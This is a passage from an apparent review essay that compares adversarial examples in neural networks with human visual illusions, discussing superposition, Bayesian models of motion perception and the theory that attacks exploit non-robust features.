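An attacker can produce such combinations on purpose. Suppose that 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, and that the target is inactive. On an ordinary input, three of the 100 might be fully active. They would add 0.15 to the target's readout, and a bias of −0.2 would remove it. If the attacker instead raises all 100 features by 0.1, each adds only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, but together they add 0.5. After the bias, the readout is 0.3, although the target is still inactive and the correct reading is 0.

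How much this helps the attacker depends on how the perturbation is limited. If each feature can change by at most 0.1, raising the target directly adds only 0.1, a fifth of what interference adds. Under an L2 limit, the 100 small changes together have a length of √100 × 0.1 = 1, and a change of that length in the target alone would add 1, twice what interference adds, although it would really change the target instead of causing a false reading of it.

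### Changing the overlap in small networks

Elhage and colleagues attacked their networks with perturbations up to a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The usual gradient search worked badly on very sparse features, because the ReLUs output zero, and so gave no gradient, 99% of the time. The researchers had to derive the attacks from the weights instead.

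Gorton and Lewis extended this work with small networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 of these networks on inputs that differed in how often each feature was active. Sparser features led to more superposition, which made the networks more vulnerable. For attacks derived from the weights, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. The researchers also tried adversarial training, in which a network trains partly on attacked inputs. The resulting networks were less vulnerable than ordinary networks trained on equally sparse inputs, and they had less superposition, storing fewer features per dimension.

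The first of these experiments is partly confounded, because making the features sparser also changes the inputs under attack. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should, if anything, hide the effect, since sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs active for an attack to work through. The fit also has exceptions. Vulnerability dipped when the networks stored features in opposite pairs, and the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would suggest. The readout formula can explain the dip. With an overlap of −1, raising one feature of a pair can only lower the other's readout, and if the other feature is inactive, the ReLU removes the false signal completely. Vulnerability therefore depends on how the overlapping features are arranged as well as how many there are.

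*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) repeated the experiment and found that the adversarially trained networks had less superposition because they dropped more features. To find out which ones, Elimadi made 30 features strong, with values up to 6, and 70 weak, with values up to 0.2. The weak ones stood for non-robust features. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity tested.

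That suggests a way to combine the two explanations of adversarial examples, since networks that learn fragile patterns would also need more overlap to store them. But these numbers make the result almost inevitable. On the sparsest inputs, about three strong features are active at once, each with a value of nearly 6, so an attack a tenth as long as the input has a length of about 1, several times the largest value a weak feature can have. Storing weak features therefore does little to improve a network's performance under such attacks. Real non-robust features may not be so easy to overwhelm.

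### Predicting an attack from the weights

A stronger test is to derive the exact perturbation from the stored features and compare it with what a search finds. Stevinson and colleagues did this with their invented task, in which the correct class is the group of inputs with the largest sum. Their network has two linear steps. The first, E, compresses the inputs into a few dimensions. The second computes each class's score as the dot product of the compressed activations with that class's direction, w. To turn class j into class k, an attacker needs to raise the difference between their scores, and under an L2 limit the best perturbation is

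δ ∝ Eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

In the trained networks, each class's inputs entered the compressed layer along roughly the same direction that the network used to read that class. The best change to an input is therefore proportional to the overlap between its class's direction and w_k − w_j. Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with three classes in two dimensions. Class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1), so an attack from class 1 to class 2 follows (−1, 1). What happens to class 3 depends on where the network has put it:

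| Direction of class 3 | Change to class 1's inputs | Change to class 2's inputs | Change to class 3's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71) | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| (0.71, −0.71) | −1 | +1 | −1.41 |

In the second network, the best attack changes class 3's inputs more than any others, although class 3 is neither the original class nor the target. This would baffle someone who saw only the perturbation. Both networks have the same number of classes and dimensions, so the amount of compression can't explain the difference.

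The researchers compared the predicted perturbations with those that PGD found, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random perturbations scored about 0.

Predicting an attack from the network's weights gives better evidence than a successful attack alone, because almost any theory can explain an attack after someone has found it. Here the weights determined, before the search began, which inputs should rise, which should fall and by how much, so the search could have proved the prediction wrong.

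However, this agreement is less specific to superposition than it seems. In a linear network, Eᵀ(w_k − w_j) is the gradient of the difference between two scores. PGD follows nearly the same gradient, so it should find nearly the same perturbation whether or not the classes overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also notes that the formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability. The agreement does hold under some changes. Adding a ReLU after the scores barely altered it. With 90 classes, a search that only estimated the gradient reached a similarity of 0.79, and one that used no gradient reached 0.55.

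The better evidence for superposition comes from experiments that changed how much the features overlap. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes in directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Without overlap, an attack can raise class B's score above class A's only by changing the inputs that belong to A or B, and a change large enough to switch the network's answer also changes the correct answer.

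They also kept the network at two dimensions and added classes. Accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 75.8% with four, 31.0% with six and 11.1% with eight. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions, higher than with four classes in two. In a third experiment, they forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs, as the formula predicts.

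### Why an attack on one network can work on another

Attacks often transfer, meaning that a perturbation built for one network also fools another trained separately. This would be puzzling if each network stored its features in its own way, but Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the training data influence how features are arranged, so networks trained on similar data may end up with similar overlaps between features.

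Stevinson and colleagues worked out that two of their linear networks have the same best perturbation if the angles between their features match. If one network's feature directions are a rotated copy of the other's, the dot products between features are the same in both, so the best perturbation is too, even though the individual weights may look completely different.

To test this, the researchers varied the correlations between inputs in the training data and trained several networks on each kind of data, starting from different random weights. Networks tend to represent features that are often active together at right angles to each other, where they don't interfere, so stronger correlations allow fewer arrangements.

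| Correlations in the training data | Resulting arrangement of classes | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | Varies from network to network | 5% |
| Classes occur in pairs | Paired classes at right angles, the rest free | 33% |
| Classes form a ring in which neighbours tend to occur together | Nearly the same in every network | 98% |

All the networks had the same architecture, so architecture can't explain the rise. But the data changed along with the arrangement, and the networks in the last row may share other things besides their angles. It would be more convincing to train networks on identical data, force them into different arrangements and see whether transfer fails.

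One of the researchers' own results makes it harder to extend this explanation to the best image classifiers. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of small patches, developed similar arrangements of categories when trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They put "cat" near "dog", for example. When the researchers instead started from a network already trained on millions of other images, accuracy came close to 100%, and the categories ended up evenly spaced, in an order that varied randomly between runs. The researchers suggest that the earlier arrangement reflected which categories the network tended to confuse. If attacks still transfer between such accurate networks, the arrangement of categories in the final layer can't be the reason.

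### Image classifiers

In a deep network, many nonlinear steps separate the pixels from the final scores, so nobody can write down the best perturbation as simply. Stevinson and colleagues tested a weaker prediction. They inserted a narrow layer just before a vision transformer's final scores and measured how far each successful perturbation pushed towards every category. They then compared this pattern with the one that the overlaps between the categories' directions predicted, leaving out the original category and the one the attack produced. In one case, an attack that turned a truck into a car also pushed down "horse" and pushed up "ship", as the overlaps predicted. The same networks also gave figures for accuracy:

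| Dimensions for ten categories | Correlation between predicted and actual pattern | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation shrinks as the overlap does, a trend that also appeared in two other kinds of image classifier and in vision transformers without a narrow layer. In these transformers, the researchers strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large weights, until most of the variation in the final layer lay along six directions instead of 29. The correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

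Some of this follows from the design of the network. With a two-dimensional layer, all ten scores depend on the same two numbers, so an attack that moves from "truck" towards "car" must also change the other eight in roughly the predicted way. With ten dimensions, the categories barely overlap, so there is little for the theory to predict. The experiment confirms that interference in the final layer affects the attack's side effects, but it doesn't show how a faint change in the pixels grows large enough to move the final layer.

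The last column of the table is stronger evidence against the view that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. Removing the compression eliminated adversarial examples in the invented task, but in the vision transformers, removing it before the final scores left accuracy under attack almost as low as before. The paper argues from this result that vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity, since the wider layer did improve accuracy on blurred and noisy images. But the result also shows that attacks can succeed without compression in that layer. Overlap in earlier layers might be responsible, or something else. The paper therefore claims that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and leaves the earlier layers to future work.

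Nobody knows which features earlier layers store, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of candidate features, using only a few at a time. Gorton and Lewis trained such autoencoders on versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that had been through different amounts of adversarial training. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust networks with less error. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because activations should be harder to rebuild when more features overlap. They had no way to change superposition directly in a network of this kind, so for ResNet18 they could show only that robustness affects superposition, not that superposition affects robustness.

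Attacked images activated more of the autoencoder's features than ordinary images did. In the last group of layers, the average rose from 126 active features to 351. This fits the idea that attacks work by raising many features slightly, although unusual inputs might activate more features for other reasons.

The inference from the autoencoder's lower error to less superposition is the weak point. Activations that vary along fewer directions would probably also be easier to reconstruct, however much the features overlap, though Gorton and Lewis say they could not think of anything else about a robust network that would lower the error.

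Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders in another way and reached a different conclusion. They measured how evenly a layer's activity is spread over the autoencoder's features and converted this into an effective number of features. Activity spread equally over 50 features counts as 50, and the number is lower if a few features dominate. In toy models with known features, the measure followed the true amount of superposition closely, with a correlation of 0.94. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should lower this number, but it did so only in some networks:

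- With only two categories to tell apart, the number of effective features rose, in some cases to twice its original value.
- With ten categories, it often fell, by up to 60%.
- Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a full-width ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features while the deeper layers gained many.

The two sets of results may be compatible. Gorton and Lewis used networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, and Bereska and colleagues found that harder tasks favour a loss of features. Even so, a network that becomes more robust while storing more features is evidence against the simple rule that more superposition means more vulnerability. A defender of the theory can reply that vulnerability depends on how the features are arranged, as the opposite pairs in the toy models suggest. That reply is plausible, but it makes the theory harder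 to test in real networks, because researchers have to measure the arrangement in a hidden layer with the same imperfect autoencoders.

### Language models

Superposition would help large language models represent more features than they have dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues give the example of Llama 3 8B, whose final layer has 4,096 dimensions for choosing among more than 128,000 tokens. They conjecture that their findings will matter for large models too. Researchers have begun to test parts of the idea on smaller models.

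*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) extended the ResNet18 result to GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Elimadi continued training copies of the model on the same text, using adversarial training for some of them. The attacks changed the model's internal representation of each token, not the tokens themselves. A sparse autoencoder's error was 2.65% lower for the most robust copy than for the ordinarily trained copy. The difference was small but consistent across three autoencoders for each model. The robust model's activations also varied more along a few main directions, so the lower error could have the same alternative explanation as the ResNet18 result.

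Elimadi then studied how the models choose the correct one of two names to complete a sentence, and counted the internal connections needed to reproduce that behaviour. Reproducing 95% of it took 2,000 connections in the robust model and 16,000 in the ordinary one. But reproducing 70% took more connections in the robust model, 1,000 compared with 512 in the ordinary one. A model whose activations are easier to break down into features therefore doesn't always have a simpler mechanism.

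If overlap between features causes errors under attack, it might also cause some errors on ordinary inputs. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that combine two facts, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. The study used only questions for which the model could answer both parts separately. The researchers estimated a direction for each part from the model's activations on the separate questions, then measured overlap by the angle between the two directions. This let them predict whether the model would fail on the combined question without running it. In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy fell as overlap increased, with a correlation of −0.855 across groups of questions, and two larger models showed a similar pattern.

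Lu and colleagues also used the overlap between the English version of a fact and the directions typical of another language to predict which facts a model would fail to recall in that language. This worked in nearly every case. The exception was Chinese in a Qwen model, possibly because that model learned facts in Chinese directly and did not have to combine the English version with the directions for Chinese.

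These predictions are harder to explain away than the autoencoder results because they concern mistakes the models made on questions that nobody had optimized. But the researchers measured the angles without changing them. Two facts may have similar directions because the model learned both poorly or because they are easy to confuse, and either could cause errors without interference. An experiment that moved the two directions apart and changed nothing else would help show whether interference causes the errors.

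## Illusions as reasonable guesses in unusual conditions

Baumgartner's theory of the Hermann grid and the superposition theory of adversarial examples both treat errors as signs of how a system is built. The nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz instead explained illusions by the assumptions the visual system makes. The image in the eye fits many possible scenes, so the visual system uses past experience to settle on one. What a person sees is therefore a best guess, and an illusion is a guess based on a usually reliable assumption that is false in this case. If Helmholtz was right, illusions are good evidence of what the visual system assumes but much weaker evidence about the cells that apply those assumptions.

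The psychologist Richard Gregory was a leading later defender of this view, and Carbon notes that he compared perception to testing hypotheses. In *Perceptual illusions and brain models*, Gregory asks whether systematic errors can be clues to how the brain works out which objects an image represents. In one example from outside vision, the smaller of two equally heavy objects can feel up to 50% heavier. The judgement must therefore depend on more than the signals from the arm, and Gregory attributes the difference to expectations people form by handling other objects.

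### Depth scaling and the Müller-Lyer figure

The Müller-Lyer figure, which Franz Carl Müller-Lyer published in 1889, contains two lines of equal length. The line whose fins open outwards (>–<) looks longer than the line whose fins fold back like arrowheads (<–>).

Gregory (1963), in *Distortion of Visual Space as Inappropriate Constancy Scaling*, explained the illusion by size constancy, the tendency of objects to look much the same size at different distances. When someone walks from five metres away to ten, their image in the observer's eye halves, yet they don't seem to shrink. The visual system must somehow enlarge things that are farther away. Gregory called this constancy scaling and argued that it goes wrong in the following way:

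1. The line with outward fins resembles the inside corner of a room, where the vertical edge is farther away than the rest of the walls.
2. The line with arrowheads resembles the outside corner of a building, where the vertical edge is the nearest part.
3. The visual system enlarges the first line relative to the second, as it would with real corners.
4. On paper the lines are equally far away, so the correction produces an error.

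If the scaling is proportional to distance, treating one line as 10% farther away makes it look 10% longer.

One difficulty is that the figure looks flat, so Gregory proposed two kinds of scaling. Secondary scaling depends on how far away something appears to be. Primary scaling responds directly to features that usually accompany distance, such as converging lines, even when the person sees no depth. Gregory attributed the illusions on paper to primary scaling.

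Gregory had good evidence for secondary scaling. A wire cube that glows in the dark, viewed with one eye, seems to reverse in depth from time to time, so that the near face becomes the far one. Whichever face appeared farther away also looked larger, although the image in the eye had not changed. He admitted that evidence for primary scaling was harder to get, and offered three observations:

- A straight line drawn across a corner of a cube on paper looks bent, and it bends the same way whichever face of the cube seems nearer.
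- People who live in houses without corners are less subject to the geometrical illusions.
- A man who lost his sight in infancy and regained it through surgery fifty years later was largely free of them.

The last two suggest that people learn the assumption from the scenes around them, but both are open to dispute. The Illusions Index's *Müller-Lyer* entry describes the effect of upbringing as controversial, and some researchers have instead studied differences in eye pigmentation. *The Müller-Lyer Illusion in Ant Foraging* cites a blind man who also experiences the illusion, presumably by touch, and who can't have acquired it by looking at the corners of rooms.

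An "assumption" here is different from a belief, since people who have measured the two lines still see them as unequal. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used this fact to argue that parts of the mind work independently of what a person knows. In *Illusion as a Cognitive Clash Rooted in Perception*, Zavagno (2023) uses it as an objection, asking why the visual system doesn't learn to correct illusions if they are errors and accuracy matters so much. A follower of Gregory could answer that a rule that works for thousands of real corners is worth keeping even if it fails on a few drawings.

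### Versions without corners

Gregory's explanation depends on the fins looking like parts of a corner. But the illusion survives when squares, dots or circles replace them, even though a row of circles is not a plausible picture of a corner. *The Müller-Lyer Illusion in a Computational Model of Biological Object Recognition* adds that the illusion also survives when the two lines are erased and only the fins remain.

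Even if the version with circles has a separate cause, that cause would probably also affect the version with arrowheads, so depth scaling would be at most one of several contributors.

Solid versions of the figure are a harder test, because the observer can see the true distances. Patricia DeLucia and Julian Hochberg stood wooden fins about two feet high in a row on a floor, with equal gaps between them. The gaps looked unequal, just as in the drawing. Secondary scaling can't explain the difference, because the observer had all the usual information about depth and neither gap was farther away than the other.

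Primary scaling might explain the illusion, since it doesn't depend on perceived depth, but this makes the theory difficult to refute. When 20 college students looked into a viewing box at solid model corners, they judged the inside corner to be nearer than the outside one. Gregory's explanation requires the outside corner to look nearer, as he had reported for glowing wire versions of the figure. If a defender answers that apparent distance is irrelevant because the scaling is primary, no measurement of apparent distance could count against the theory.

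*The cost of aiming for the best answers* describes another result that is hard to reconcile with Gregory's description of a distortion of visual space. In one version of the figure, people misjudge the length of a line but not the positions of its endpoints. If the space around the line had stretched, the endpoints should have appeared farther apart. According to the paper, people judge length from the image on the retina, but they judge position partly from where their eyes are pointing.

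Several rival explanations don't involve depth. R. H. Day proposed that the overall size of the figure influences the judgement of the line inside it, and outward fins make the whole figure longer. *Testing day* calls this a theory of perceptual compromise. According to *The Muller-lyer illusion explained and its theoretical importance reconsidered* (1996), signals about position become less precise as they pass through cells with larger and larger receptive fields, so the brain has to average over many neurons, and the fins pull the average outwards or inwards. *Complex cells decrease errors for the Müller-Lyer illusion* reports that HMAX, a computer model of object recognition, has the same bias as people, and that both make larger errors when the fins form a sharper angle with the line. These explanations account for the version with circles more easily than Gregory's does, though the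 averaging theory has to explain why people place the endpoints correctly.

Experience may still contribute to some of these illusions. In the Ponzo figure, two equal bars lie between converging lines that look like a railway track, and the upper bar looks longer. Poom (2019), in *Influences of orientation on the Ponzo, contrast, and Craik-O'Brien-Cornsweet illusions*, had people adjust one of two discs in a similar figure until both looked the same size. The strength of the illusion changed when the figure was upside down. Gregory's theory can explain this change, because the ground usually recedes upwards in a person's view, whereas simple theories about neighbouring shapes and contrasts predict no change. But both the illusion and the effect of turning the figure persisted when the surrounding lines were incompatible with the discs being at different distances. Poom also cites findings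 that the illusion disappears when vertical lines replace the horizontal bars, and reverses when the angle between the converging lines is wide enough.

For these figures, the evidence supports some influence of experience, but not Gregory's particular assumption. An effect of experience also does not rule out a simpler mechanism. Poom points out that experience might strengthen the neural connections for some orientations more than others, and those connections could produce the illusion without calculating any distances.

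### A preference for slow motion

Gregory's theory predicts which line should look longer, but not by how much. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, turned Helmholtz's idea into a formula for perceived motion. They assumed that the eye's measurements of motion are noisy and that slow motions are more common than fast ones.

Their method is Bayesian, meaning that it combines a prior (how probable each speed was before any measurement) with a likelihood (how well each speed would account for the measurement). In one dimension, let m be the measured speed, v a possible true speed, σ² the variance of the noise and σₚ² the variance of the prior, which peaks at zero. The probability of v after the measurement is then

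P(v | m) ∝ exp(−(m − v)² / 2σ²) × exp(−v² / 2σₚ²)

The first factor favours speeds close to the measurement and the second favours speeds close to zero. The product is greatest where (m − v)/σ² = v/σₚ², which gives

estimate = m × σₚ² / (σₚ² + σ²)

Suppose the measured speed is 10 and the prior variance is 4. The estimate is 10 × 4/(4 + 1) = 8 when the noise variance is 1, and 10 × 4/(4 + 4) = 5 when it is 4. If lower contrast makes the measurement noisier, as Weiss and colleagues assumed, a faint pattern should look slower than a bold one moving at the same speed. It generally does, which may partly explain why drivers tend to speed up in fog.

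The same idea explains some errors in perceived direction. Through a small window, a viewer can see only how fast an edge moves at right angles to itself, because movement along its length is invisible. Weiss and colleagues used a rhombus that moves horizontally. A narrow, slanted rhombus appears to move horizontally at high contrast but diagonally at low contrast, while a fat one appears to move roughly horizontally at both.

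To see why, suppose that the long axis of the rhombus lies at 45°, so that its motion consists of 7 units across that axis and 7 units along it. In a narrow rhombus all four edges run nearly along the axis, so they give a much poorer measurement of the motion in that direction. With invented noise variances and a prior variance of 4, applying the formula to each part separately gives:

| Rhombus | Noise variance, across and along | Estimated motion, across and along | Error in direction |
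|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, high contrast | 0.01 and 0.36 | 7.0 and 6.4 | 2° |
| Narrow, low contrast | 1 and 36 | 5.6 and 0.7 | 38° |
| Fat, low contrast | 1 and 1.5 | 5.6 and 5.1 | 3° |

At low contrast, the narrow rhombus loses most of its estimated motion along the axis, leaving diagonal motion. Earlier researchers had described such results with two rules, one that finds the single motion consistent with every edge and one that averages the motions of the edges, and they had to specify when each rule applies. The Bayesian model produces both results with one calculation.

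Weiss and colleagues compared the model with published experiments on several other effects:

- When two overlapping gratings (patterns of parallel stripes) move together, people see the motion as shifted towards the direction of the grating with higher contrast. The shift is smaller when both gratings have more contrast.
- At low contrast, people can see a slanted line as moving upwards when it is moving downwards. They do far worse than chance at judging its direction.
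- When the true direction of two combined gratings lies outside the directions of both, people at low contrast can misjudge it by about 55°. When it lies between the two directions, they are mostly right.
- The error in direction also depends on the angle between the gratings and on their relative speeds.

The model reproduced the general pattern in each case using one adjustable number, the ratio of noise to prior width. Weiss and colleagues set this ratio by hand for each experiment, which gave them some freedom to fit the results. But varying it over a hundredfold range didn't change the model's general predictions for the rhombus. No value could make the model predict that people would be more accurate with narrow rhombuses than with fat ones, so observing that would have refuted it. In a commentary on the paper, Geisler wrote that human vision may be closer to optimal than researchers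 had believed.

### When fainter patterns look faster

One old result didn't fit. In 1982 Peter Thompson reported that lowering a grating's contrast made it seem to move faster when more than eight stripes passed a fixed point each second (8 Hz). Weiss and colleagues set this result aside because Thompson and Leland Stone, using a better method in 1992, had failed to reproduce it and suspected an artefact.

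Thompson, Brooks and Hammett (2006), in *Speed can go up as well as down at low contrast*, found the reversal again. They proposed that the visual system works out speed from the ratio of activity in two channels, one that responds best to slow changes and one that responds best to fast changes. When the motion is slow, lower contrast weakens the slow channel proportionately less than the fast one, so the motion looks slower. When the motion is fast, lower contrast weakens the fast channel less, so the motion looks faster.

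In the Bayesian formula, more noise always moves the estimate towards zero. A reversal requires changing the prior or the measurement.

In *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception*, Stocker and Simoncelli (2006) estimated the prior from people's behaviour instead of assuming its shape. The average error alone isn't enough to do this, because a prior variance of 8 with a noise variance of 2 gives the same estimate as 4 with 1. But noise also makes a person's answers vary from trial to trial, so they could estimate the noise from that variation and then the prior from the average error. Five people judged which of two gratings moved faster. For all five, the estimated prior fell as speed increased, which supports the assumption of slow motion. At high speeds it fell much less steeply than the bell curve Weiss and colleagues had used, and for some participants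 the older model did little better than random guessing.

None of the five showed the reversal, at speeds up to 12 degrees of visual angle per second. Stocker and Simoncelli added that if they had found it, they could have fitted it with "a prior that increases at high speeds". Their approximate formula shows how:

estimate = m + a × σ²

Here a is the slope of the logarithm of the prior near the measured speed. If a is +0.5 and the measured speed is 10, the estimate is 10.5 when the noise variance is 1 and 12 when it is 4, so the fainter pattern, with the larger variance, now looks faster.

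This repair has trouble explaining a detail of the 2006 findings, described in *Contrast dependency and prior expectations in human speed perception* (Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès, 2014). The speed at which the effect reversed depended on the width of the stripes. It was 3–4 degrees per second for wide stripes and 1.25–1.75 for stripes a quarter as wide. At 2 degrees per second, lower contrast should therefore make the wide stripes look slower and the narrow ones look faster. A prior for speed has only one slope at 2 degrees per second, so it can't produce both effects, and the visual system would need a different prior for each pattern.

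Sotiropoulos and colleagues tested six people over five days and found only a hint of the reversal, in one person at the highest speed and lowest contrasts, and it was not statistically significant. They did find a different problem for the Bayesian model. As the gratings moved faster, contrast affected perceived speed less among faint gratings but more among bolder ones. A single prior can't produce both trends, and the researchers saw no good reason to assume separate priors for faint and bold gratings. They kept the single prior but replaced the measurement, which the Bayesian model assumes is accurate on average, with the output of the two-channel model. This combination fitted the data better than the Bayesian model alone.

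Hassan and Hammett (2015), in *Perceptual biases are inconsistent with Bayesian encoding of speed*, tested a case where the two theories predict different results. They argued that dimming the whole display should reduce precision equally for faint and bold patterns, so a Bayesian model predicts no change in the effect of contrast. The two-channel model predicts a change, because dim light is known to weaken the slow channel more. Five people compared the speeds of a faint grating and a bold one. On the brighter display, the faint grating looked slower at up to 8 Hz and faster at 16 Hz. At a tenth of that brightness, the slowing was weaker and had vanished by 8 Hz, as the two-channel model predicted.

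Hassan and Hammett also found that people told speeds apart about equally well at both contrasts. This challenges the Bayesian explanation, which requires speed estimates to be noisier for faint patterns. The evidence is thin, though, since only five people took part, and Stocker and Simoncelli had inferred more noise at low contrast from their own five participants. Researchers are still testing whether contrast affects this noise, for example in *Does contrast modulate estimation noise in visual speed perception?* (Yu, Kemp and Domini, 2026).

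Defenders of the prior have also re-examined dim light, where moving objects look faster. This seems to contradict the model if darkness makes measurements noisier. But *Perceived speed at low luminance* (2022) reports that people were better at telling speeds apart in dim light, because differences in apparent contrast gave them an extra cue. So critics can't simply assume that darkness adds noise to judgements of speed.

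### Whether a prior can explain any illusion

In 2012, Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called many such explanations "Bayesian just-so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's tales of how animals got their features. They argued that researchers can make almost any behaviour look like a rational guess by choosing the prior, the noise and the penalties for different errors after seeing the data. They also complained that researchers seldom compared Bayesian models with simpler alternatives.

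If a prior favoring slow speeds explains why faint patterns look slower, and one favoring fast speeds would explain why they look faster, then neither observation alone is much evidence that people use a prior.

Gregory's example of the weights raises a similar worry. People expect a small object to be light. If they combined that expectation with the signals from the arm in the way the formula combines a prior with a measurement, the small object should feel lighter than it is. Instead, it feels heavier than a large object of the same weight. Perception moves away from the expectation, rather than towards it as in the motion illusions. A Bayesian might explain this by assuming that people estimate density as well as weight, but without independent evidence for that assumption, the explanation would be open to the same charge.

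Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater, Dennis Norris and Alexandre Pouget replied to Bowers and Davis that Bayesian modelling is a framework for building theories. They argued that experiments can refute particular models built with the framework, but that no single experiment can refute the framework itself. They also denied that its main purpose is to show that people are optimal. A model can help identify the problem people are solving and the assumptions they bring to it, even if they solve it imperfectly.

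That is a fair defence of the framework, but it doesn't justify a particular prior that someone chose to fit the data. To be justified, the prior has to predict something else. Weiss and colleagues suggested basing the prior on measurements of how fast things actually move in natural scenes. They also predicted that people who greatly underestimate the speed of faint gratings should make large errors with combined gratings, since the same ratio of noise to prior governs both. Stocker and Simoncelli proposed a similar test, in which a prior estimated from one task would have to predict the same person's behaviour in another. They warned that this might not be straightforward, because the prior could depend on details such as where on the retina the pattern falls. Every such dependence makes the model more realistic, but also makes it easier to adjust after a failed prediction.

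### One assumption, several mechanisms

Even a well-tested prior wouldn't establish the mechanism behind an illusion. In 1963, Gregory declined to specify the neural processes behind constancy scaling, and thought it impossible to do so at the time. Weiss and colleagues likewise say their model describes perception without specifying an implementation.

In the worked example, the formula multiplies the measured speed by 0.8 when the noise variance is 1 and by 0.5 when it is 4. One circuit could store a range of possible speeds with their probabilities and combine them by Bayes' rule. Another could turn down its response to faint patterns by the right amount, without representing any probabilities. Both would give 8 and 5, so no measurement of these two illusions could distinguish the circuits. Someone who knew only the errors might correctly conclude that the system behaves as if slow motion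 were more likely, but still be wrong about how it calculates speed.

Stocker and Simoncelli describe two possibilities for where the brain applies the prior. Neurons in area MT, a region of the visual cortex that responds strongly to motion, might supply the noisy measurement, with the prior applied later. Or their activity might already represent the final estimate, in which case it should change with contrast in the same way as perceived speed.

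Brain recordings can narrow the choice, but they need interpreting too. Hassan and Hammett discuss a 2014 experiment in which Brett Vintch and Justin Gardner used brain scans to measure activity in the primary visual cortex while people watched moving patterns. The activity shifted with contrast much as perceived speed does. Vintch and Gardner took this as evidence of a prior for slow motion, but acknowledged that two channels with different sensitivities could produce the same result. They tested speeds only up to 4 degrees per second, well below those at which Hassan and Hammett expect fainter patterns to start looking faster.

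## Attacks as evidence of patterns learned from data

Helmholtz traced illusions to what experience teaches the visual system about the world. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain attacks on neural networks similarly. They argue that photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that predict what the picture shows. Training a network only for accuracy does nothing to stop it from using these patterns, and an attack works by reversing them. If this is right, the network's answer to an attacked image is a reasonable inference from cues that are usually reliable.

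### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" more broadly than researchers who mean a direction in a network's activations. For them it is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that over the whole dataset it averages zero and has a variance of 1. With two classes, a label y of 1 or −1, and E standing for the average over the data, their definitions are:

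- A feature is *useful* if it tends to agree with the label: E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero.
- It is *robustly useful* if it still does so after the worst perturbation the attacker may add: E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero.
- It is *useful but non-robust* if it agrees with the label on ordinary inputs, but the average under attack falls below zero, so that it points to the wrong label.

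Suppose that half of the images show cats (y = 1) and half show dogs (y = −1). One input, x₁, is always 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and another, x₂, is always 0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs. After scaling, the two features are f₁ = x₁ and f₂ = 20x₂, and both have a usefulness (the average of y × f) of 1, the highest possible. An attacker who can change each input by 0.1 lowers the average for f₁ only to 0.9, but lowers the average for f₂ to 1 − 20 × 0.1 = −1, so f₂ now indicates the wrong animal in every image. Ordinary training rewards a network equally for using either feature.

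Ilyas and colleagues also worked out a case in which the most accurate classifier possible is vulnerable. The two classes form bell-shaped clouds of points centered at μ and −μ. If the inputs vary independently, the best classifier gives each input the weight μ/σ², where σ² is its variance. An input with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 is as informative as one with a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01, but their weights are 1 and 10, so an attacker with an L2 limit should change the second input ten times as much as the first.

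Adversarial training amounts to treating each input as more variable than it really is. The variance in the formula for the weights becomes

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

where λ is smaller for stronger attacks. With λ = 10, the weights in the example become 0.84 and 0.73. The classifier gives up some accuracy by relying less on the second input, and the attacker gains much less by changing it.

### Training on attacked images with the wrong labels

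These examples show that non-robust features could exist. To find out whether real photographs contain them, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment:

1. Train a network on ordinary images in the usual way.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one on the list.
3. Use PGD to perturb the image slightly until the network assigns it to the target class.
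4. Replace the correct label with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these relabelled images alone.
6. Test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

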